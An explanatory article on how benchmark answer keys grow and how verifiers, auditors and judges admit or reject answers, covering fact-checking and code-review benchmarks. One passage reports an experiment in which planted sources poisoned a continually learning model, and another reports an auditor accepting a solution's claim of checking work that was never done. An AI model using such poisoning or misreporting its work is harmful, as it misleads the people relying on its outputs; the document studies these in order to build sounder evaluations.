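The raw agreement was 95.1%. The 99.03% figure is probably optimistic because nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the person and the model agreed. The person made 27 known mistakes and may have made others that matched the model's.

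In the remaining disagreement, an agent gave a year as 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The judge accepted the answer because the benchmark requires only one valid supporting source. The 99% therefore measures how well the judge confirms that a source supports an answer. A contradicting source does not count against the answer, even if the agent cites it.

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research findings. It gives agents the data from 40 published studies and a neutral goal, but withholds the conclusions. The agents report whatever they find. A judge model then scores each finding on 29 items, using the code the agent ran and the results it produced. A traceable chain from data to claim is worth 45 of the 100 points, robustness 15 and control tests 15. The remaining 25 cover tests on independent data, novelty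 and falsifiability.

An agent's two best findings are worth up to 80 points of its score for a task. It can earn up to ten more points for reporting several adequately supported findings, and up to ten for matching the original study's findings. It loses five points for each claim that its own results or a recomputation clearly contradict, with a maximum deduction of ten points. A well-supported finding that the original researchers never reported can therefore score highly, whereas FIRE-Bench would count it as a false positive.

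Four agents running on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned 78–81% of the points for traceable evidence but only 11–16% of the points for control tests. In one task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a physical resonance but could come from the interpolation method. An agent that reports a resonance can point to real spikes in its output, but only a comparison of interpolation methods would show whether the claim is true. Yang and colleagues have not yet compared their judge with human experts or a second model, so their benchmark, unlike the other two, has no agreement figure.

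### How many of the admitted answers are right

Even an accurate verifier can admit many wrong answers if most of what it sees is wrong. Let *q* be the share of unlisted answers that are right, *s* the rate at which the verifier accepts right ones and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Out of *N* unlisted answers, *qN* are right and the verifier accepts *qsN* of them. The other (1 − *q*)*N* are wrong, and it accepts (1 − *q*)*fN* of those. The share of admitted answers that are right is therefore

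$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the unlisted answers are right, 90% of the answers it accepts are right. If only a tenth of the unlisted answers are right, 50% of the answers it accepts are right.

This matters more as a key fills up. Suppose agents submit 200 unlisted answers, 100 of them right, and the verifier admits 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Ten of those right answers are still missing from the key. If the next agents find all ten and also submit 90 new wrong answers, the verifier admits nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The verifier is as accurate as before, but *q* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 because most right answers no longer count as unlisted. Better agents would slow this decline by making fewer errors. Unless the maintainer records rejections, agents can also resubmit old wrong answers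 in each round, and the verifier may then admit them.

Low values of *q* are realistic. Only about a third of the pooled pairs in SCIFACT-OPEN were correct, and at most about a tenth of an agent's false positives in FIRE-Bench were plausible alternatives.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages. The first two columns of figures below are derived from its results, and the last two are calculated with the formula.

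| Verifier | Supported claims accepted (*s*) | Unsupported claims accepted (*f*) | Admissions right if *q* = 0.5 | Admissions right if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% | 66% | 18% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 8% | 86% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | 85% | 39% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% | 88% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% | 89% | 48% |

At *q* = 0.1, more than half of the answers each verifier admitted would be wrong, even if an answer counts as right whenever the passage supports it. These are old or small models, and newer ones should do better. But much of the difference between these verifiers is in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues compared three of them at settings that caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three performed about equally well. A maintainer can therefore reduce false admissions by raising the threshold, but this also rejects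 more right answers.

The rates also depend on the material being checked. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of supported claims in the labelled set, yet none of the five verifiers flagged more than about 18% of the citations in a set of agents' answers. To use the formula, a maintainer has to measure *s* and *f* on the kind of answers the key will receive.

The same trade-off appears among newer models. Leung and colleagues tested their judges on 624 claim-citation pairs from a report with many planted errors, where only 115 of the citations supported the claim. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 of those 115 pairs and 71 of the other 509, so 57% of its acceptances were right. GPT-OSS-120B accepted fewer supported claims, about 61, but only 12 unsupported ones, so 84% of its acceptances were right.

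Accepting more of the right answers does little to raise the share of accepted answers that are right. At *q* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.1, a verifier that accepted every right answer would raise that share only from 50% to 53%. To reach 90% with *s* at 0.9, *f* would have to fall to about 1%. One way to lower *f* is to recheck only the answers that the verifier is about to accept, as *CoVer* does with its final test, though a second check will also reject some right answers.

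### Judges that accept nothing without a source

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, October 2026) shows how much *s* can depend on whether a claim comes with a source. The experiment used language models that keep learning from a stream of true and false claims, and a judge model had to approve each claim first. Some claims concerned invented people, so the judge could not know from its training whether they were true. Others contradicted real facts. The researchers treated some of these as lies and some as legitimate updates, which were true within the experiment.

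Two judges each had to answer "True" or "False" for about 3,300 claims. When a source sentence existed, the judge was given it and told that it was correct.

| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Accepted by Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
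| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges rejected every true new fact that came without a source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much the same way in another run. It approved about two of roughly 170 lies and rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims. The true claims it rejected were almost exactly the ones without a source.

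The judges' caution was reasonable, since they could not distinguish a true unsourced claim about a stranger from a false one. But they could not answer "undecidable", so they marked these claims as false. A growing answer key that used such a verifier would add only well-documented answers. The same bias affects *PeopleSearchBench*, whose web searches may underrate people with little presence online.

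The judges also rejected 60–70% of the updates that had a source, despite being told to trust the source. These updates were false in reality, so a well-informed judge had some reason to reject them, and judges might accept real changes more often. Even so, a correct answer that contradicts a common belief may need stronger evidence than the judge's instructions require.

The judges accepted few lies, but none of those lies came with a source that supported it. In a separate test, Metales and Grabenheinrich let claims bypass the judge if a trusted source stated the same thing, and planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts. By the end, the learning model treated 29% of those lies as true, up from 8%. Agents usually cite sources for their wrong answers too, so the accuracy of a growing answer key depends most on how often its verifier accepts false claims that come with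 a source. The experiment did not measure this for the judges.

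## Settling disputes with the existing key

The maintainer rejected Mill Lane Bridge because the city engineer's register gave its opening year as 1903. Suppose the maintainer recorded that verdict and the reason for it, and a year later another agent names the same bridge and cites an 1898 newspaper that describes carts crossing it. The maintainer now has to weigh the newspaper against the register. Similar disputes arise when an agent presents evidence that an answer already on the key is wrong.

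*DeepFact*, by a team from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, describes a procedure called Audit-then-Score for settling such disputes. The team used it to build DeepFact-Bench, which tests agents that check the facts in long research reports.

DeepFact-Bench has a fixed set of claims, each with a verdict, and a successful dispute changes a verdict without adding a claim. The same procedure works for a growing key, because a maintainer can write any unlisted answer as a claim. For example, "Mill Lane Bridge opened before 1900" currently has the verdict "contradicted", and adding the bridge to the key means changing that verdict to "supported". The procedure helps less with an answer that nobody has submitted before, because there is no recorded argument against it and whoever judges it has to look for contrary evidence from scratch.

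### How Audit-then-Score works

Each entry in DeepFact-Bench consists of a sentence, the report it came from, a verdict and a written rationale for the verdict. A sentence is "supported" only if sources cover every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. This is stricter than the rule in Mind2Web 2, where one valid source is enough. The whole sentence is "contradictory" if a reliable source contradicts any part and no equally strong source supports that part. A sentence is "inconclusive" if the evidence is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution.

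The system being tested, called the challenger, gives a verdict and rationale for every claim. Where its verdict differs from the key's, an auditor compares its rationale with the one in the key and accepts the change if the challenger's is stronger. The auditor can be a person or a model, and does the job of the verifier in a growing key. The accepted changes go into a new version of the key, and the challenger is scored only after that.

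Suppose the challenger agrees with the old key on *a* of *N* claims, and the auditor accepts *c* of its disputes. Its accuracy on the new version is

$$\frac{a + c}{N}$$

If a challenger agrees with the key on 80 of 100 claims and has 12 disputes accepted, it scores 92%, compared with 80% under the old key. Under this rule, disputing a verdict can raise the challenger's score but never lower it. Nobody re-examines the 80 agreed claims, so if the challenger and the key are both wrong about one of them, the challenger gets credit for its mistake.

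### How accurate the experts were alone

The team first measured how well experts did without auditing, to find out whether auditing improves a key. It recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the relevant area and wrote six research questions about that area. Three deep research systems then each wrote two reports per expert, and the expert chose the one from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies five experts.

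A single report can contain hundreds of claims, so the team sampled about 40 from each, favouring those that were central to the report's argument or that an automated checker had flagged as probably false.

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were known-answer checks, hidden items whose correct verdict the team knew in advance. The team made 120 of them by inserting errors into real sentences. One edit swapped two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil, so each got credit for the other's finding. Another changed "about one ARG [antibiotic resistance gene] per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. A third removed the caveats from a finding about language learners, so persistence became the primary factor instead of one among several. This method needs little expertise, since the team only had to confirm that each edit had made the sentence wrong. The other 23 checks were narrow, correct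 statements with a citation that a model and then a person had confirmed.

The experts got only 60.8% of the checks right on their own (87 of 143), although they reported high confidence and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, because 120 of the checks were inserted errors. The published totals imply that the experts accepted between 33 and 56 of these errors, depending on how many correct statements they wrongly rejected, so most of their mistakes came from trusting false statements. At that rate, an expert working alone would let many wrong answers onto a growing key.

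Lack of time may explain some of this. The whole project took just over 400 expert-hours, and 65.5% of the time spent on the test set went into this first round. Even if all 400 hours had gone into the test set, the first round would have averaged only about 25 minutes per claim. In a pilot, a single hard claim could take hours, and people's attention faded over long sessions. Adding a second checker didn't help much in the pilot, because anyone from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first.

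*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, also found that experts struggle to verify claims. Agreement between its experts, corrected for chance, was only 0.39 out of a possible 1. Professional fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

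### What changed when experts audited agents

The same experts then audited three agents in turn, starting with SmolAgents, a general-purpose open-source agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checking agent, which reads the whole report, plans searches, summarises the documents it finds and then queries each one for details the summary left out. The experts weren't told how good each agent was, only that both its verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

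| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the rise to the difference between the two jobs. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence and judge it, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect because the same experts returned to the same claims in every round, and each agent was stronger than the one before. No comparison group rechecked its own verdicts without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from looking again.

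The experts' scores would also have risen if they had grown more suspicious, since most of the checks were false. But they didn't start rejecting everything. In the final version, only 27% of the test claims other than the inserted errors are unsupported.

For the first audit round, the paper also reports how the agent's verdict affected the expert's. Its percentages correspond to the following counts.

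| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after auditing | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

After auditing, the expert was right on 115 of the 143 checks, more than either the expert alone (87) or the agent alone (104). The agent corrected the expert on 32 checks and misled the expert on four.

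The 2.8% makes the experts sound harder to mislead than they were, because the agent could only mislead them when it was wrong and they were right. That happened 23 times, and they gave way in four of them, or 17%. When the agent was right and they were wrong, they accepted its correction in 32 cases out of 40, or 80%. So 32 of the 36 changes they accepted were correct, or 89%, though as with any verifier, that share would fall if the agent were wrong in more of the disputes. (With just 23 cases behind it, the 17% is a rough estimate.)

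Other challengers may be right much less often than this agent was. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks. It flagged questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key's. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative sources, then checked about 1,000 of these questions and found that the models were right and the key wrong in 23.8% of them, while the key was right in 65.4%. Most of the rest were uncertain. Changing the keys to match the models on these questions would have made the keys less accurate.

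The last row of the table shows the errors missed by examining only disputes. On 16 checks the expert and the agent made the same mistake, so they had no dispute to examine and the verdicts did not change. A later challenger can still catch such errors if it does not make the same mistakes.

### Agents as auditors

The team then tested whether agents could replace the experts as auditors. Each of the three agents first judged the claims alone. Each then audited another agent's verdicts, deciding which of the two had the better case wherever they disagreed. In every pairing, the result was more accurate on the checks than the audited agent had been alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse. The researchers conclude that accuracy was limited by the evidence the two agents had found, rather than by the auditor's skill at comparing arguments.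 If so, a key stops improving when challengers stop bringing new evidence, however good the auditor is.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for automatic auditing. Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, and the third used the same language model as one of them, so their mistakes probably overlapped. Each agent was also a party to the disputes it settled. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models audit solutions to science problems for shortcuts, but barred them from auditing their own. GPT-5.2 had flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models' solutions. The researchers call this mild leniency, though GPT-5.2's solutions may have been better.

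More seriously, an auditor that compares written arguments can be misled by an argument that describes work nobody did. In the same study, one solution included a claim that a number had been exhaustively checked and was prime. The auditor accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

DeepFact-Eval made a related mistake with a literature claim. A report claimed that some research trains dedicated models to score long texts, citing a paper that describes earlier work that way. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper supports it. The human expert rejected it because the earlier work had used existing language models as judges. An auditor that read only the two rationales would have had to decide which account of the earlier work to believe.

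### Auditing fewer disputes, or requiring two approvals

Auditing every dispute is expensive, so the team used the experts' recorded decisions to simulate auditing only a random share of the disputes in each round. Unaudited disputes did not change the key.

| Share of disputes audited | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
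| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disputes gave nearly the same final accuracy as auditing all of them, a difference of two checks out of 143. Auditing half of them for three rounds matched two rounds of full auditing. The lower rates catch up partly because an auditor gets another chance to correct a wrong verdict if the next challenger also disagrees with it. An unlisted answer might not get that second chance, because the next agent may never mention it. A maintainer of a growing key who audits only a sample should therefore keep the unaudited answers in a queue.

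The team also tried accepting a change only if a human auditor and an agent auditor both approved it. This raised accuracy in round 2 from 86% to 88% but lowered it in round 3 from 90.9% to 90.2%. The gain amounts to about three checks and the loss to one, so the test doesn't settle whether two approvals are better than one. The results also don't show how many good and how many bad changes the second approval blocked. Those counts would matter for a growing key, because a maintainer might accept losing some correct answers to keep wrong ones out.

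### Disputes about wording

Audit-then-Score settles each dispute by keeping or changing the verdict, but sometimes the problem is the claim itself. DeepFact-Eval, when the team tried it on an older fact-checking dataset, disputed the statement that Lawson, a convenience store chain, "was first established in 1975", which the dataset's key marked as true. The Japanese company does date from 1975, but the brand began with an American dairy shop in 1939, so neither verdict is clearly right unless the claim specifies "in Japan".

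*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process in which a disagreement between a model judge and a human label can lead to correcting the label, revising the guidelines or improving the judge. The maintainer of a growing key also has to revise the guidelines when a dispute turns on an unclear definition. If two agents disagree about whether a footbridge counts as a bridge, the maintainer has to settle the definition and then apply it to every answer on the key.

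Overstated claims raise a similar difficulty. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) scored the main conclusions of research reports from 1 to 5 by how far they went beyond the cited evidence. Across four sets of questions, about half of the conclusions from Claude Opus 5.5 and a quarter of those from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, which the researchers count as materially overstated. They argue that yes-or-no verdicts don't capture overstatement well, because the sources often support a weaker version of the claim.

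DeepFact-Bench catches some overstatement. For example, one sentence called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to certain scheduling problems, and an expert marked it "inconclusive" because recent reviews don't establish that the method beats the alternatives. But when the team scores agents, it merges "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported", so an overstated claim counts the same as an invented one. When a key consists of research findings, a maintainer would often do better to add the narrower version of a claim than to accept or reject the original.

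Singha Roy and colleagues also use one agent to collect evidence for each claim and another to look for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Audit-then-Score has no agent in the second role. The challenger argues for its own verdict, and the only opposing case is what the key already records. The key may have nothing recorded against a new answer, so an agent that searches for contrary evidence would be especially useful there.

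### What the audits cost

The three audit rounds together took 34.5% of the expert time on the test set, about half as much as the original labelling. The work fell because each round produced fewer disputes and each dispute took less time. Per claim, the first audit round took a little over half as long as the original labelling, and the next two took about 30% as long.

Paying experts costs far more than running the agents. The team paid outside experts an average of about $30 an hour, or roughly $12,000 for 400 hours. Running DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices, or about $720 for all 621 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

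The work of maintaining a growing key probably won't fall as quickly as it did in this study, where the experts already knew the reports, the claims and much of the evidence by the later rounds. Checking takes less work when an answer comes back, as Mill Lane Bridge did, but a new bridge or research finding needs a full first check.

### Rules for keeping the key up to date

The team plans to leave most future audits to agents and bring in experts occasionally until accuracy on the known-answer checks reaches 100%. That target may be slightly too high, because when the experts later reviewed the checks, they confirmed all but one (99.3%).

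An audit starts only if a new challenger does better on the checks than the current key. This saves money, but it would be a poor rule for a growing key, because a system that is mediocre overall can still find a bridge that all the others have missed.

The maintainers also watch accuracy on the hidden checks to see whether the key is getting worse. Repeated changes could gradually fit the key to the reasoning style or search habits of the agents that propose and audit them. The maintainers therefore schedule an expert re-audit once accumulated updates exceed about 5% of the verdicts, or 31 claims in the test set.

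The experts' inconsistency is larger than that threshold. About a month after the last round, they judged the ordinary claims again, this time with every agent's argument in view, and gave the same verdict on 92.7% of them. A re-audit could therefore change about 7% of the verdicts even if the agents had introduced no errors. To tell drift from ordinary inconsistency, the maintainers could ask the experts to re-judge some claims whose verdicts no agent had changed.

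Updates stop when the audit budget runs out, when accuracy on the checks levels off above a target, or on a date set in advance. Each version comes with a list of accepted changes, and anyone reporting a score must name the version. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrects a standard test of word meanings and publishes a fuller record. Models help choose which items to inspect, lexicographers review them, and a rule fixed in advance settles disagreements. The release shows who inspected each item and what each reviewer chose, so an outsider can reconstruct any change.

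### DeepFact-Eval's score on a key it helped revise

DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% accuracy on the final DeepFact-Bench with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best earlier research agent in the comparison, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%, and the best conventional fact-checking program scored 58.5%. The conference version of *DeepFact* describes the release used for this comparison as frozen, but the team froze it after two rounds in which DeepFact-Eval had been the challenger. The key therefore already included changes that DeepFact-Eval had proposed and experts had accepted, while GPT-Researcher had no chance to dispute a verdict. Pooling gives a similar advantage to the systems in the pool.

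The advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-Researcher disagreed with the key on about 192 claims and finished 89 claims behind DeepFact-Eval. Each dispute it won would add one claim to its score and could remove one from DeepFact-Eval's, so it would need to win at least 45 to tie. If about 9% of the key's verdicts are still wrong, as the checks suggest, only about 56 errors remain. GPT-Researcher would have to be right, and DeepFact-Eval wrong, about most of them. No other system beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer checks, where disputes couldn't change the correct verdicts. However, the team wrote those checks from a list of errors it had seen in its own pilot.

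The results on other datasets have a similar bias. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the key of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, on 159 of 188 items. The researchers examined the 29 disagreements and decided that the evidence on file for 12 of them didn't support the key's verdict. Experts could resolve only 10 of the other 17, and sided with DeepFact-Eval on four. The researchers counted the 12 as correct for DeepFact-Eval, along with about seven of the 17 by applying the experts' 40% rate to all of them. This raised the estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Nobody checked the 159 agreements for shared mistakes, so the review could only raise the estimate.

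To test whether its main results depended on a few reports, the team repeatedly drew 15 reports at random from the 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. Expert accuracy rose 4.9 points from round 2 to round 3, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The interval for DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher was 7.4 to 23.3 points. This method treats each expert's three reports as independent, but one careful or careless expert affects all three. With only five experts, the real uncertainty is probably larger. No other team appears to have repeated the study with new experts.

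DeepFact-Eval is not accurate enough to admit answers on its own, despite its lead. Its published scores with GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted 88% of the supported claims and 20–25% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, if only 10% of the unlisted answers sent to it were right, about 30% of the answers it accepted would be right.

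## Code review and bug finding, where evidence can be run

Disputes about software are sometimes easier to settle than disputes between written accounts, because the verifier can run the program. If a reviewer reports that a function crashes on a list containing the number 1, anyone can call the function with that list and see whether it crashes.

Nobody knows how many defects a large program has, so an answer key for bug finding is almost certainly incomplete. But a verifier can confirm some unlisted defects by running a test, without relying on a source's account. For both reasons, software is a good place to try out a growing answer key.

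Most of the relevant benchmarks concern code review. A developer proposes a change to a program, and other developers read it and comment on any problems. The project then merges the change (adds it to the program) or sends it back. Several companies sell AI tools that write such comments. The original human reviewers' comments are an obvious but incomplete answer key, because the reviewers often had little time and overlooked problems.

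### Asking models what the reviewers missed

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 200 code changes in 50 popular open-source projects, in ten programming languages. A language model condensed the original review discussions into 391 comments that each described a problem. Six models then reviewed the same changes through two review systems, and another model removed duplicates.

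Eighty software engineers checked the results, including 2,145 model-written comments. Two engineers who knew the programming language judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. The reviewers accepted 1,114 new comments, about half of those the models proposed, which raised the key from 391 entries to 1,505. The paper reports this as a 285% increase in "issue coverage". That figure compares the new entries with the old ones, so it doesn't measure what share of all the problems in those 200 changes the key now covers.

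That share may still be low. The six models found only 31 of the 391 problems that the human reviewers raised. Of the 1,145 entries the models found, 1,027 (90%) were each found by only one model. In SCIFACT-OPEN, the equivalent figure for newly accepted pairs was 61%. Some of the 1,027 may be duplicates that the merging model missed, but with so little overlap, a seventh model would probably have added many more entries. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fully comprehensive key "remains a formidable challenge".

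Precision on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, even after the key nearly quadrupled. GPT-5.2, reviewing each change without extra context, had 47.1% recall and 7.0% precision. Those scores imply it wrote roughly 10,000 comments, about 9,400 of which counted as wrong. The engineers had judged only 2,145 model comments in total, so they probably never saw most of the 9,400. All five models in the published results also contributed to the key, which gives them an advantage over any newcomer.

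The key also contains many entries that no test could confirm. The engineers classed 709 of the 1,505 as code defects, 117 as performance problems and 53 as security weaknesses. The other 626 concern readability and ease of maintenance. In one published example, the suggestion is to delete an empty function or add a comment explaining its purpose. This is reasonable advice, but running the program can't show whether it is right.

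### One set of 50 changes, several answer keys

Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, published an early comparison of such tools, *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)*. Greptile says it took ten bug fixes from each of five open-source projects, traced each bug back to the change that introduced it, and submitted that change to five tools. A tool got credit if it commented on the faulty line and explained the bug's effect. The answer key therefore listed one real bug per change.

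Greptile's tool came first, catching 41 of the 50 bugs. The page calls the evaluation "independent", although Greptile designed it, ran it and sells the winning tool. Greptile counted only comments that identified one of the 50 bugs and ignored all others, right or wrong, so commenting heavily did not lower a tool's score. Greptile rated its own tool's noise as high.

In December 2025 Augment, a competitor of Greptile, reused the 50 changes with a larger answer key. Utture (2025) explains in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* that Greptile's key left out several important problems in many of the changes. Augment reviewed each change by hand, added the missing problems and checked them "against tool outputs". Any comment that matched nothing on the new key counted as an error. Augment's tool had the highest F-score, 59%, compared with 49% for Cursor's Bugbot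 and 45% for Greptile.

According to a later post, *How we built a high-quality AI code review agent* (Utture, 2026), Augment's answer key includes valid issues that agents found and human reviewers missed. Neither post identifies the agents. If Augment's own tool was one of them, it had the advantage that pooling gives to systems whose answers are pooled.

Martian is independent of the tools it ranks. The fixed part of its *Code Review Bench* uses 50 changes from the same five projects, and a language model matches the tools' comments to the answer key. In *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, Qodo, another vendor, traces all three tests to the same collection of changes. The table gives each tool's recall. The Martian figures come from Augment's post, which lists only a few tools.

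| Tool | Greptile's test (July 2025) | Augment's test (December 2025) | Martian's benchmark (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | not tested | 55% | 62.8% |
| Greptile | 82% | 45% | – |
| Cursor Bugbot | 58% | 41% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% | 53.3% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% | – |
| Graphite | 6% | not tested | 8.8% |

A larger answer key could explain Greptile's fall from 82% to 45%, though *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026) may also be right to treat the fall as a sign that results depend on who runs the test. If the enlarged key had 137 entries, the size of Martian's in March 2026, a tool that found 41 of the original 50 bugs and 21 of the 87 added ones would score 82% on the old key and 45% on the new one. The tools also changed between July and December, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the key.

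Jai works for DeepSource, which sells a rival product, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. By February 2026, every vendor that had published a benchmark had ranked first in its own benchmark. Propel reused Augment's dataset and reported an F1 of 64%, ahead of Augment's 59%. On Tenki's page *Benchmarking AI Code Reviewers*, Elsayed reports that Tenki's tool caught 84 of 122 bugs, while the next best tools caught 44.

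The best evidence for Augment's tool comes from tests that Augment didn't run. The tool came first on Martian's fixed benchmark, with an F1 of 53.8% compared with 44.9% for Bugbot, and second on Qodo's, which uses different code changes. The Martian result is less independent than it looks if Martian's answer key includes Augment's additions.

These keys also differ in size. Entelligence AI's *AI Code Review Benchmark Study* lists 132 problems in 50 changes from the same five projects, whereas Jai had counted 67 in the company's benchmark. Martian's key has 137 entries according to Augment's post and 173 according to Qodo's page. Graphite's tool found 12 of the 137. If it found none of the other 36, the same output would have a recall of 6.9% on the longer key, down from 8.8%.

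### Three ways to score a valid unlisted comment

When valid review comments were missing from the answer key, Augment and the AACR-Bench team added them. Other researchers have put such comments in a separate category or stopped reporting precision.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, used a separate category. They took real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of software issues and their fixes, and found the change that had introduced each one. The key has one known bug per change. A judge model labels each comment as a hit on that bug (*H*), as a valid suggestion about something else (*S*) or as noise. With *R* comments in total, the scores include

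$$\text{precision} = \frac{H}{R} \qquad \text{usefulness rate} = \frac{H+S}{R}$$

The November 2026 revision, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), pairs the usefulness rate with the share of known bugs that an agent detects.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers find more problems when they can see the record of how a coding agent wrote the code, including its plans and failed attempts. A model produced the 882 comments in the answer key by comparing each agent's code with a reference solution. Because the reference is only one valid design, a reviewer's comment that matches nothing in the key may still be right. The researchers therefore considered precision misleading and reported only recall.

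For example, two agents might review a change with one known bug. Agent A makes ten comments, of which one identifies the known bug, four identify other real bugs and five are wrong. Agent B makes one comment, which identifies the known bug.

| Treatment of the four other bugs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | precision 10%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Add them to the key | precision 50%, recall 100% | precision 100%, recall 20% |
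| Put them in a separate category | detection 100%, usefulness 50% | detection 100%, usefulness 100% |
| Report no precision | recall 100% | recall 100% |

Only the enlarged key shows that B missed four bugs. Enlarging the key also makes checking mistakes more harmful, because a wrong entry lowers the recall of every agent that didn't report it. With a separate category for valid suggestions, a comment wrongly labeled as valid benefits only the agent that made it. The separate category also keeps detection scores comparable when new agents arrive, because the key stays the same.

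CR-Bench-v2 scores usefulness and bug detection separately. The judges rated 78.0% of comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best agents detected about a third. However, "valid suggestion" covers both a second serious bug and a point of style, so the usefulness rate doesn't show whether an agent finds unlisted bugs or suggests tidier code.

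The category also depends heavily on the judge. Of the three judge models in CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems their highest usefulness rate and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave all nine their lowest. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched their majority label on 71.7%. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%. Because the labels are this uncertain, it is safer to keep most of these comments in a separate category than to add them to the answer key.

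It is honest to omit precision when nobody has checked the unlisted comments, but readers then can't tell whether an agent raised its recall by guessing more. Comment counts partly answer this question in Luo and colleagues' study. Reviewers who saw only the code recovered 23.0% of the key's comments, while the best method, which turned the development record into a list of questions to check, recovered 30.4%. Across all six setups, that method produced 1,994 comments, only 2.5% more than the code-only reviewers' 1,945, so volume doesn't explain the gain. The share of its unlisted comments that were wrong is still unknown.

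### Turning review comments into tests

None of these scores requires running the code. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to base an answer key on tests. They started their benchmark, c-CRAB, with 1,313 human review comments. A model discarded those that didn't describe a specific, checkable problem, which left 595. For each of these, a model tried to write a test that failed on the original code and passed on the corrected version. It succeeded for 481.

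For example, one comment warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. The test calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return `False`. In the last step, a coding agent received the human comment but not the test, and had to fix the code so that it passed the test. After this step, 234 comments from 184 code changes remained.

The researchers score each AI reviewer by giving its comments to the same coding agent, letting the agent revise the code, and then running the tests. Claude Code's comments led to passes on 32.1% of the tests, Devin's on 24.8%, PR-Agent's on 23.1% and Codex's on 20.1%. Together, the four reviewers' comments led to passes on 41.5%.

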